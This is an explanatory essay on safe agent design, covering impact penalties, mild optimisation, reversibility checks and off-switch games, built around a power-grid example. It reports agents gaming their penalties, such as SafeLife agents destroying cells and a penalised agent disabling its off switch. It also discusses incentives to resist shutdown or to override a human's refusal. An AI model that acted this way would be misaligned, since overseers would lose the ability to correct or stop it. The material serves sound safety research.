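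*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* doubts that limiting optimisation is worth the lost performance, because it restricts an agent's harmless planning too. The loss is small on the grid, where the quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 gets 32.2 of the 37.4 units available at a 1% cascade probability. That is because the engineers already choose large retuning fairly often. An agent used to find plans that nobody would have tried, such as a new cancer treatment, would lose much more.

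### Agents that maximise nothing

A more radical approach is to give the agent a target instead of something to maximise. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which the user specifies an *aspiration*, a set of acceptable values for the expected totals of several quantities. For example, a shopper might want ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, at no more than a euro each. The agent never combines fruit and money into a single score.

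*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* explains the simplest version, with one quantity and an exact target for its average.

1. The agent works out the highest and lowest expected total it could reach from each situation, and after each action.
2. It picks one action whose expected total would be at or below the target, and another whose total would be at or above it.
3. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the target.
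4. After seeing what happens, it adjusts the target to fit what it can still reach, and repeats.

If the agent's model is correct and the target was reachable at the start, this procedure always meets it. Suppose someone wants four apples on average from a market that sells them in packs of three, with a limit of two packs. They could walk there, buy one pack, and buy a second one time in three. Or they could take a bus that arrives before closing two times in three, and buy two packs whenever it does. A maximiser usually has only one best policy, but there are usually many policies that meet a target like this, so a designer can add safety criteria for choosing among them.

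Those criteria are essential, because an average can meet the target even when some of the possible outcomes are terrible. An agent that had to restore the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level might choose at random between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. A grid agent with a target of 20 in the routine column could meet it on average by always choosing small retuning, or by loosening the protection one month in three and otherwise doing nothing. In a cascade, the expected loss is zero under small retuning and 667 under the mixture. An agent that simply prefers less variable scores would choose small retuning, even if its model doesn't include cascades.

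But that preference helps only because the company set a modest target. If the target were 60, the agent could meet it only by loosening the protection every month. The design also assumes that the agent has an adequate world model and a fixed decision procedure that doesn't emerge from training. The second assumption rules out building the agent as a single large neural network.

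## Can limiting side effects replace knowing what matters?

Optimising less hard makes extreme plans less likely, but it doesn't discourage an agent from causing side effects. A designer could instead penalise the agent for changing the world more than its task requires. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) explain that this might work because people have already arranged much of their surroundings to suit themselves. A penalty on large changes is therefore a rough substitute for everything the designer forgot to mention.

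In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) proposed the utility function *U* = *u* − *μR*. Here *u* is an ordinary goal such as filtering spam, *R* measures the AI's impact compared with a world where nobody switched it on, and *μ* sets how heavily that impact counts against the goal. They put an upper limit on *u* so that success can never outweigh an enormous impact. For example, if *u* lies between 0 and 1 and doing nothing has no impact, the AI never accepts an impact greater than 1/*μ*.

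*R* is hard to define because every action changes something. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI that serves a capricious voter apricots for breakfast instead of biscuits, which decides a very close election. They don't want to count this as a high impact, because many other small events could have done the same and nobody could have predicted it. They suggest describing the world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices in Shanghai. They would penalise the AI for changing how probable the values of these facts are, since it could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of them.

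### Two measures of impact

Later researchers looked for measures that a learning agent could calculate for itself. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this reward at each step:

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

The first term is the task reward. The second is the penalty, where *d* measures how far the actual state *s* is from a comparison state *s*′, and *β* is the penalty weight.

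A simple choice for *d* is whether the agent can still get back to the comparison state. But an agent that makes an omelette has to break eggs, and after that it would pay the same penalty whether or not it also set fire to the kitchen. *Relative reachability* instead measures how many states the agent has put out of reach:

$$d_{RR}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big)$$

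Here 𝒮 is the set of all states, and *R*(*s*; *x*) measures how easily the agent can reach state *x* from state *s*. In the simplest version, *R*(*s*; *x*) is 1 if the agent can reach *x* from *s* and 0 if it can't.

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which Turner (2022) describes in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, considers goals instead of states. The designer supplies *n* extra reward functions, which can be random. If *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could expect from goal *i* after taking action *a*, and ∅ means doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes

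$$R_{AUP}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

The idea is that an agent that can still achieve many arbitrary goals can probably also achieve whatever people turn out to want.

AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that avoids being shut down becomes better able to achieve almost any goal. In Turner's tests, an agent penalised only for losses disabled its off switch, while one penalised for both left it alone. But penalising gains can also discourage an agent from making useful improvements.

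### A vase in the way

Suppose a robot has to cross a three-by-three grid of squares, from the middle of the left side to the middle of the right, with a vase in the centre. Reaching the goal adds 10 to its score and each step subtracts 1. The robot can go straight through in two steps and break the vase, or go round it in four.

The room has 17 states, because the robot can be in any of eight squares while the vase is intact and any of nine once it is broken. The robot can reach all 17 at the start, but only nine after the vase breaks, so the relative reachability penalty for breaking it is 8/17 of *β*. Going round the vase carries no penalty because the robot can always walk back. The table counts the penalty for breaking the vase once. In its last column, the goal is in the vase's square, so the robot can't do the task without breaking the vase.

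| Penalty weight *β* | Straight through | Way round | Goal in the vase's square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| 20 | −1.4 | 6.0 | −0.4 |

The robot goes round the vase if *β* is above 4.25. If the task requires breaking the vase, the robot stands still once *β* is above about 19.1, because standing still is worth 0 and doing the task is then worth less. Any *β* between those values gives sensible behaviour in both cases.

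The relative reachability penalty grows more slowly as similar damage is repeated. Suppose there are 100 vases and the robot's position is ignored. Breaking the first vase puts half of all combinations of whole and broken vases out of reach. Breaking the second removes another quarter, and the third an eighth. Breaking ten vases gives a penalty of 0.999*β*, and breaking the other 90 adds almost nothing. The penalty therefore gives a robot that has to break several vases little reason to spare the rest. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people care about, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback, but this brings back part of the problem the penalty was meant to avoid, which is working out what matters to people.

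### What should the agent compare the world with?

The most obvious comparison is with the *starting state*, but this can make an agent block natural change. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. If the customer ate the sushi, the agent could no longer reach any state in which the sushi exists, so the agent takes the dish off the belt first.

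Comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had *never acted* solves this problem, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it can lead the agent to undo the good it has done. Suppose the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off the belt before the vase falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a side effect. After collecting its reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt to remove that side effect.

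AUP compares acting with doing nothing at only the most recent step. The agent is penalized for the rescue once, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by reversing it. But this comparison can miss delayed harm. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, one step later the vase will break whether or not the agent acts again. The usual remedy is to simulate what would happen after each option and compare the results.

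*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows that even that isn't enough. In its example, an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the simulation, the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside, the open door is part of the default future, so the agent has no reason to go back and close it.

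An agent should therefore undo some of its effects and not others. Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing the results with a world where the agent never acted, and rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to stop the agent undoing its work might also make it ignore harm that comes with the finished task. The agent would also have a reason to resist being switched off, and many tasks are never finished.

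Doing nothing isn't always safe, either. If a driver does nothing on a winding road, the car will crash and any coffee in it will spill. An agent that compares its driving with doing nothing therefore gets no penalty for spilling the coffee. An agent that continuously balances supply and demand on a power grid would have the same problem.

### The grid agent with a penalty

Loosening the grid's protection is reversible, so relative reachability does not penalize the new settings themselves. It penalizes only the lasting damage that the agent expects. If the agent's model does not include a cascade, the agent will loosen the protection however high the penalty weight is.

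A cruder measure could do better. Suppose the company penalises the distance between the old and new settings, which is 1 for small retuning, 5 for large retuning and 10 for loosened protection. With the routine column as the proxy, the plans score 20 − *β*, 35 − 5*β* and 60 − 10*β*. The agent loosens the protection if *β* is below about 4.4, chooses small retuning if *β* is between 4.4 and 20, and leaves the grid alone if *β* is higher. This works even if the model doesn't include a cascade, but only because the most dangerous plan also changes the settings most. If the company could loosen the protection by changing a single number, with a distance of 1, that plan would score higher than small retuning at every value of *β*.

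### From small puzzles to SafeLife

The early experiments used puzzles with few states. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues rewarded agents for staying able to complete possible future tasks. In a world without chance, this gives the same incentives as relative reachability. In one puzzle, an agent had to collect three coins without wedging boxes against walls. It caused three side effects per attempt when it had no protection against them, or when it was rewarded only for being able to return to the start. Calculating the future-task reward exactly ran out of memory, but using a neural network to estimate it cut the side effects to about one per attempt.

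Turner found that AUP needed surprisingly little information. In a puzzle with one box, five random goals were enough to keep the agent from pushing the box into a corner. But if *λ* was above 1, the agent never finished the task, because finishing ended the episode and removed its chance to achieve any other goal.

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test, a game in which cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns, but its reward doesn't account for damage to the fragile green patterns nearby. Wainwright and Eckersley tried a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. On one building task, raising the penalty's weight from 0 to 2 cut the side-effect score from 0.35 to 0.13, but also cut the share of the task completed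 from 48% to 27%. On a navigation task, a weight of only 0.1 cut the share of levels completed from 64% to 6.7% without reducing side effects. Some agents destroyed the cells that generate new life, which kept the board closer to its starting state.

AUP did better. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) gave the agent a single extra goal, to maximise a number that a neural network calculated from the screen. The table compares AUP with the same learning method without a penalty.

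| SafeLife task | Reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | higher | 28% as many |
| Build patterns, more green cells | lower | 63% as many |
| Remove patterns | about the same | about 75% as many |
| Build patterns amid random growth | 111% as much | 39% as many |

A side-effect penalty therefore doesn't have to make a learning agent less useful. But the researchers trained and tested the agents on the same eight levels, and side effects tended to increase when they used more levels. The simple penalty on changed cells caused fewer side effects than AUP on the second and third tasks, though it usually earned nothing on levels with random growth. With a high enough *λ*, the AUP agent stopped moving.

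### Large effects, small effects and loopholes

The size of a change doesn't show whether it is good or bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. It might choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. No penalty weight fixes this, because the AI would shut the plant down under a high one and still favour the toxic reaction under a lower one. The same kind of penalty would discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so for free.

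Chaotic surroundings make it even harder to find a good weight. Almost any action eventually changes the weather, and an agent that predicts consequences well will expect more of these changes. A high weight then stops it from acting at all, while a low one may permit real damage. Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful, but if the range of good weights is narrow, they can go from too high to too low in a single step.

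Armstrong and Levinstein reply that designers could make a specific exception for the large effect they want, since people can usually describe that effect much more easily than all the ones they don't want. This seems reasonable for a task like finding a drug for one disease, but it is less helpful for a task meant to change many things at once, like rebuilding a region's power grid.

Small effects can also add up. Under a penalty, an agent weighs side effects against the value of its work, so it can cause more of them when the work is more valuable. Armstrong and Levinstein's limit of 1/*μ* applies to one AI with one goal. If their effects add, a thousand copies could each stay just below the limit and together have up to a thousand times the impact of one.

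A capable agent might also find a flaw in the measure itself. GreaterWrong's *Mild optimization* points out that a low-impact agent still tries as hard as it can to push its measured impact towards zero, which would tend to break a measure with even a subtle flaw. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge a similar problem, that an AI that had already taken over the world could set all their billions of variables to the expected values, so the penalty has to stop it before then. The SafeLife agents that destroyed sources of new life show on a small scale how an agent can reduce its penalty by doing damage. Combining a side-effect penalty with milder optimisation should help, because the agent would then try less hard to maximise the proxy and minimise the penalty.

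### Can a language-model agent take an action back?

There is still little evidence that these penalties work at scale. In its exact form, relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impossible for a real computer system. Recent work on language-model agents mostly addresses the narrower question of whether anyone can undo a particular action. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which developers can always roll back, from the agent's changes to the outside world, which they can only partly reverse.

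In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a gate that looks for steps to reverse each proposed action. It scores the sequence by its weakest step and blocks the action if the score is below 0.8. They tested the gate with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks. Average task reward rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of the six models on airline tasks, but it improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. The two strongest models did worse with the gate on both airline and retail tasks. This may be partly because customers often request irreversible actions, such as cancelling an order. Kang and colleagues note that task reward doesn't directly measure how much harm the gate prevented.

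An alternative is to train the agent to recognise such actions. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) labels tools by their effects and trains small models to ask for confirmation before any destructive action. It counts sending an email as destructive because nobody can make the recipients forget it. Training raised one model's success rate on familiar kinds of task from 53% to 99%, but the habit of asking carried over only partly to unfamiliar tools. Models that were never shown the labels learned to associate confirmation with particular tool names.

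Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, rated 536 tools on a five-level scale of reversibility. Such ratings depend on judgment. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested, only 75 matched the original draft. Waghmare and Sufi then applied their approval rules to recordings of earlier agent runs. In 29 runs, an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. Their rules would have required approval for that action in all 29, compared with 18 under a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes data. All 11 extra cases came from treating web visits as a possible way to leak information. In ordinary runs, their rules would have required 1,904 approvals, compared with 1,895 under the simpler rule. The recordings can't show what the agents would have done if approval had been refused.

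Waghmare and Sufi also tested how well people can recover from an agent's changes. Restoring a saved copy of a file removed the agent's edits, but it also erased work that somebody else had done since. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created made the database look exactly as it did before, but also destroyed a row that another user had added. An agent that compared the world with its starting state would count that as a perfect recovery.

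## When should an agent stop, ask for help or change course?

Even a good backup can't reverse every action, so an agent has to decide when to delay an irreversible step. Economists have studied this choice since 1974, when Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry, in separate work, argued that the chance to learn more strengthens the case for waiting. The usual example is a forest that its owners could clear for farmland. If they preserve it now, they can still clear it once they know what it is worth, but they can't undo the clearing. The value of keeping the choice open until information arrives is called *quasi-option value*.

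Suppose that acting now gains 100 with probability 0.9 and loses 500 with probability 0.1, so it is worth 40 on average. Waiting reduces the payoff by 10. If waiting always reveals the bad case, the agent will act only in the good one, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines quasi-option value as the value of waiting minus the value of the best immediate commitment, which here is 80 − 40 = 40. This argument doesn't require the agent to be risk-averse.

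Warnings are rarely perfect. If waiting reveals a share *d* of bad cases and raises no false alarms, it is worth 30 + 50*d*, which beats acting now if *d* is more than a fifth. If it also raises a false alarm in a tenth of the good cases, *d* has to be more than 38%. If the danger gives no warning, waiting is worth only 30, because the agent loses value by delaying and learns nothing. If the agent could undo its action after losing only 50, acting at once would be worth 85, which is more than waiting would be worth even with a perfect warning.

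An irreversible step can still be the right one. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress in *Quasi-Option Value* that the original argument was only that irreversibility lowers the benefits of acting, which people should then weigh against the costs as usual. They also distinguish information that arrives whether or not one acts from information that only acting can produce. Biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without clearing any of it, but an oil company may have to drill a few wells to find out whether there is oil. When only acting can produce the information, the prospect of learning is a reason to start on a small scale.

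A grid company might similarly try loosening protection at one substation. It would learn something about local faults but, even if the trial succeeded, little about cascades, because they spread through the connections between pieces of equipment.

The value an agent places on information also depends on what it thinks it might learn. Suppose an inspection could reveal whether the coming month will be routine, bring a hidden fault or bring a cascade. The grid agent would then loosen the protection in routine months and retune a little in the others. Its expected utility would be 58.7, which is 21.3 more than if it loosened the protection without an inspection. If its model leaves out cascades, it values the same inspection at only 1.2, because it expects to learn only about hidden faults, so it would skip an inspection that reduced its utility by 5.

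Few studies have measured how much quasi-option value matters in practice. The OECD cites one on forests in Costa Rica, which found that quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count benefits to other countries. The chapter also warns that delay can itself do irreversible damage. Governments that wait for better climate science avoid spending money they can't recover, but the planet may keep warming in the meantime.

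### Stopping training early

Developers can also stop training an agent before it pushes a proxy too far. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) worked out a rule for when to stop. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. Expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of policies, and the proxy's direction is at some angle to that of the true reward.

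At first the agent can move straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises true reward if the angle is less than 90 degrees. Eventually some frequency reaches zero and can't go any lower, so the agent has to turn and follow the boundary of what is possible. Each turn takes it further from the proxy's direction, and after one of them true reward may start to fall. The rule is as follows:

1. The designer supplies an upper limit *θ* on the angle between the proxy and true reward.
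2. At each stage, the designer measures how much proxy reward the agent gains per unit of distance, as a share of what it would gain by moving straight in the proxy's direction. This share is cos *φ*, where *φ* is the angle between the agent's path and the proxy.
3. Training stops as soon as the share is less than sin *θ*.

The angle between the agent's path and true reward is at most *φ* + *θ*. True reward can't fall while that sum is 90 degrees or less, or equivalently while cos *φ* ≥ sin *θ*. If the gain per unit of distance only shrinks during training, as it roughly does for many methods, the rule also picks the point on the path with the highest guaranteed true reward.

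The table shows the rule applied to the grid. The agent at first chooses each plan a quarter of the time, and the company trains it on the routine column. The probability of a cascade is 2%, which makes the angle between the proxy and expected true utility about 55 degrees.

| Point in training | Leave as is | Small retuning | Large retuning | Loosen protection | Share of maximum gain on the way there | True utility |
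|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | – | 16.6 |
| First turn | 0% | 17% | 30% | 52% | 100% | 21.3 |
| Second turn | 0% | 0% | 27% | 73% | 65% | 20.3 |
| End | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 40% | 16.8 |

The sine of 55 degrees is 0.82, so the rule stops the agent at the first turn, just before true utility starts to fall. The result is better than that of full training but well below the 29.8 the agent would get by always choosing large retuning. If the company wrongly believed that the probability of a cascade was 1%, it would calculate an angle of about 18 degrees, whose sine is 0.32, so the rule would let training run to the end.

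Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments. Without it, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. With the correct angle, the rule prevented every such fall, but the average loss of reward was 10% to 44%, depending on the type and size of environment. Setting the angle too large only makes training stop too soon, but setting it too small may give no protection.

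One suggestion is for designers to estimate the angle between the proxy and true rewards by asking experts to judge true reward directly. But experts who had never thought of a cascade would put the angle at about 1 degree. Early stopping is therefore most useful when people know roughly how bad their proxy is and would rather lose some performance than risk a decline.

### Watching for trouble

Neth suggests a simpler rule for an agent already at work. When things get worse, people should stop the agent, look for a better proxy and start again. They can often tell whether things are getting better or worse, even if they can't say by how much. The rule doesn't guarantee any improvement, since things might get worse immediately, but it should prevent a long decline.

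Harm may take time to appear. Suppose postponing maintenance saves a company 10 units a month, but each month of postponement leads to 30 units of repairs a year later. The company sees only gains for twelve months. If it stops postponing maintenance when the first repair bill arrives, it has saved 120 units but owes 360 for repairs.

It can also be hard to tell what caused a decline. A natural disaster can make a useful agent look harmful, and good luck can hide the damage done by a bad one. The company could let the agent run half of a group of similar regions and compare them with the other half, which would reveal a steady loss of reliability fairly quickly. The comparison probably wouldn't reveal an increase in the risk of a rare blackout, and a cascading failure might spread from one half to the other.

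Neth adds that an organisation may have legal or institutional reasons to continue with a failing proxy. This is a good reason to decide beforehand what would make the organisation stop. Policy analysts do this by choosing warning signs to monitor and setting a *trigger* for each, a value at which a prepared response begins. The trigger has to leave enough time for the response. If a flood barrier takes 15 years to build and the sea is rising by a centimetre a year, a city has to start building while the water is still at least 15 centimetres below the level its old barrier can handle.

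For the grid, the company could monitor the overload readings described earlier, which appear in 90% of cascades, 1% of hidden faults and 0.01% of routine months. It could loosen the protection but have it restored automatically whenever those readings appear. If restoring it in time prevents all loss from a cascade, it always comes back in time, and the probability of a cascade is 1%, the expected utility of loosening rises from 37.4 to 55.4. If the protection comes back in time in only half of the cascades that trigger it, expected utility is 46.4. The trigger works even if the agent's model doesn't include cascades, provided the agent can't override it, but an engineer has to know which readings to watch.

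### Asking a mentor

A more general trigger is unfamiliarity: the agent asks for help whenever its situation is too unlike those it knows. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied when this is enough to prevent a catastrophe, by which they mean any irreparable harm. In their model, the agent meets a new input *x<sub>t</sub>* at each step. It either takes an action *y<sub>t</sub>* or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff *μ<sub>t</sub>* is the chance of getting through that step without a catastrophe, so the chance of getting through *T* steps is the product

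$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

Over many steps, small risks reduce the product of an agent's payoffs much more than their average. An agent with a 99.9% chance of surviving each step has an average payoff of 99.9% however long it runs, but only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand steps. The agent never observes its payoffs, because in practice people see only whether a catastrophe happened.

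The goal is for the agent to become nearly as safe as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. Plaut and colleagues assume that what the mentor does in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. More precisely, using the mentor's action from one input on another lowers the payoff by at most *L* times the distance between them.

They prove that this isn't enough, because in the worst case an agent whose rate of asking falls towards zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections, each with its own correct action, so asking in one section teaches the agent nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, two possible actions and a million steps, *L* is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and will be wrong about 450,000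 times. Each mistake has no more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but the agent's chance of avoiding one over all those mistakes is about 1 in 77,000.

The mentor in this proof follows an extremely complicated policy. An agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class has a policy for every possible pattern of answers. For example, rules that allow loosened protection only when demand is below some level have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule allows loosening at the higher of two demand levels and forbids it at the lower.

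If the VC dimension is finite and the inputs aren't too concentrated on a few values, the following method works. (It also works for any sequence of inputs if the class satisfies a stricter condition.)

1. The agent gives a weight to each candidate policy. At random steps it asks the mentor, and it lowers the weight of every policy that would have done something else.
2. At other steps, it picks a policy at random in proportion to the weights.
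3. Before following that policy, it finds the most similar past input for which the mentor took the same action. If even that one is too different, it asks.

The first two parts keep mistakes rare, and the third limits how dangerous each mistake can be. As the number of steps grows, the difference between the agent's chance of catastrophe and the mentor's approaches zero, as does the rate at which the agent asks for help.

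The rate of asking may fall very slowly, though. If *n* numbers describe each input, the bound on the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to *T*<sup>(4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)</sup>. To halve the bound on its rate of asking, the agent has to run 64 times as long when *n* is 1, and about four trillion times as long when *n* is 10. An agent might do far better than the bound, but the theorem gives little reason to expect that an agent managing a grid with thousands of sensors will soon need less help.

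*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that also have to earn reward. Its example of the difficulty amounts to a choice between two unmarked doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent on its own can't learn which is which without risking permanently low reward. The paper proves that if the agent has a mentor, and under similar assumptions about learnability, its average reward approaches the mentor's while its rate of asking for help falls to zero.

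Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, which defers when its worst case looks too bad, needs a collection of world-models that includes the true one. Agents that ask for help in unfamiliar situations instead need a good measure of similarity. If someone had rewired part of the grid without adding sensors, the readings might look familiar even though the danger was new, and the agent wouldn't ask. The guarantees also only compare the agent with its mentor, so they provide little safety if the mentor would loosen the protection too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that where no reliably safe mentor exists, it may be better not to use an agent at all.

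### Would an agent let people switch it off?

The agent discussed so far accepts being stopped because its designers built it that way. An agent that maximises expected utility might instead disable its off switch, since it can't achieve much once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes conditions under which such an agent would have a reason not to disable it.

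In their game, a robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide. The robot wants whatever the human wants but is unsure of the action's utility to the human, *U*. Switching off is worth zero. A rational human who knows *U* will approve the action only if *U* is at least zero, so deferring is worth the left side of this inequality and the better of the other two options is worth the right side:

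$$E[\max(U,0)]\;\ge\;\max(E[U],0)$$

Deferring is therefore never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. In an example from Stuart Russell, a robot is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice will approve, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

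The argument for deferring depends on the robot's uncertainty. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli and colleagues, 2025) proves that if people sometimes make mistakes, a robot that is certain about their utilities never does best by deferring, because deferring is worth a weighted average of acting and switching off, which is less than the better of the two. For example, a grid agent whose model omits cascading failures might be sure that loosening the protection is worth 58 and switching off is worth 0. If it thinks its operators wrongly refuse 5% of the time, it values deferring at 55.1 and would rather not ask. An agent whose model misses a serious risk can therefore lose its incentive to defer when people most need it to.

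*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) raises two further objections. First, an agent may not value learning what people want. The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Risk-weighted agents and agents with ranges of probabilities sometimes prefer to avoid information, as the maxmin agent did with Ellsberg's urn. Some rules designed to make agents more cautious could therefore weaken their reason to defer. Exact Bayesian updating is also too hard to compute in general, and a sensible agent would allow for errors in its own updating.

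Second, people may give misleading answers, because they misspeak, lie or don't know what they want. Suppose the robot thinks the hotel is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to Alice. Booking is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answers are always right. If they are wrong with probability *ε*, whatever her true preference, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*ε*. If *ε* is above about 1.2%, the robot does better by booking without asking.

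This robot still values information, since it would lose nothing by hearing Alice's answer if it could then do as it liked. With an error rate of 2%, however, it would book the hotel even if she said no. Deferring requires it to obey her answer as well as learn from it.

The robot estimates that deferring at that error rate would lose only about a third of a unit. If its estimates are good, people lose little either way. But they wanted an off switch in case its estimates were bad, and Neth points out that specifying good initial beliefs about human preferences is probably as hard as specifying the right reward. This objection seems right, and it is a reason not to rely on incentives alone. Requiring approval before certain irreversible steps, whatever the agent expects to gain, would be safer than hoping that its calculations favour asking.

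The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has code to delete some files. The assistant knows whether the code is for version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the user knows which version the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely.

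| Computer runs | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to approve only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If the assistant runs code for version 1.0 without asking and asks about the rest, the average is 1.75. The assistant and the user want the same thing and the user is perfectly rational, but under the best policy the assistant still acts without asking half the time. Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often. If the assistant could tell the user everything it had observed, the user could safely make every decision.

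An operator who has never thought of a cascade doesn't fit any of these games. They would approve loosened protection every time, so asking them would only add delay. The company might do better to ask someone who investigates blackouts, or to have the agent report unusual readings along with its proposal.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, presents theorems suggesting that agents that satisfy some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of their off switch, even when this means giving up something else they value. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. With some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility but ignores how its choices change the probability of each length. Suppose disabling the off switch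 uses up resources that the grid agent needs for its work. The agent would then do slightly worse whether it ran for one month or for twelve, and it would ignore the increased chance of running for twelve. It would therefore leave the switch alone without having to be uncertain about anything, but somebody would still need to know when to press it.

### When stopping is itself dangerous

Switching an agent off can be dangerous. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and think it would be reckless to give the child a prominent off switch. Garber and colleagues account for unsafe shutdowns by letting the payoff from switching off depend on the state of the world. In the original off-switch game, that payoff is always zero.

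A good fallback lets people act on much weaker warnings. Suppose an alarm suggests that an agent balancing supply and demand for a grid company has gone wrong. If the alarm is right, letting the agent continue will cost 500 units. Cutting it off abruptly will cost 300 whether or not the alarm is right, so the company should do that only if it thinks the alarm is more than 60% likely to be right. If a simpler controller can take over at a cost of 20, the company should switch to it whenever that probability is above 4%.

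If the alarm is 50% likely to be right, letting the agent continue costs 250 on average, while switching to the simpler controller costs 20. If such an alarm occurs once every 50 months, the company should be willing to spend up to 4.6 units a month on keeping the controller ready. Part of that should pay for testing the controller. If it fails one time in ten and a failure costs 300, the average cost of switching rises to 48, and the company should switch only if the alarm is more than about 10% likely to be right.

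The controller shouldn't depend on the agent's model, or the same omission could make both fail. It also has to be able to take over from any state the agent leaves the grid in. An agent that gradually ran the grid closer to its limits might bring it to a point the simpler controller couldn't handle, even if each change was easy to reverse on its own. The company could prevent this by simulating a handover before each change and rejecting the change if the controller couldn't keep the grid stable afterward.
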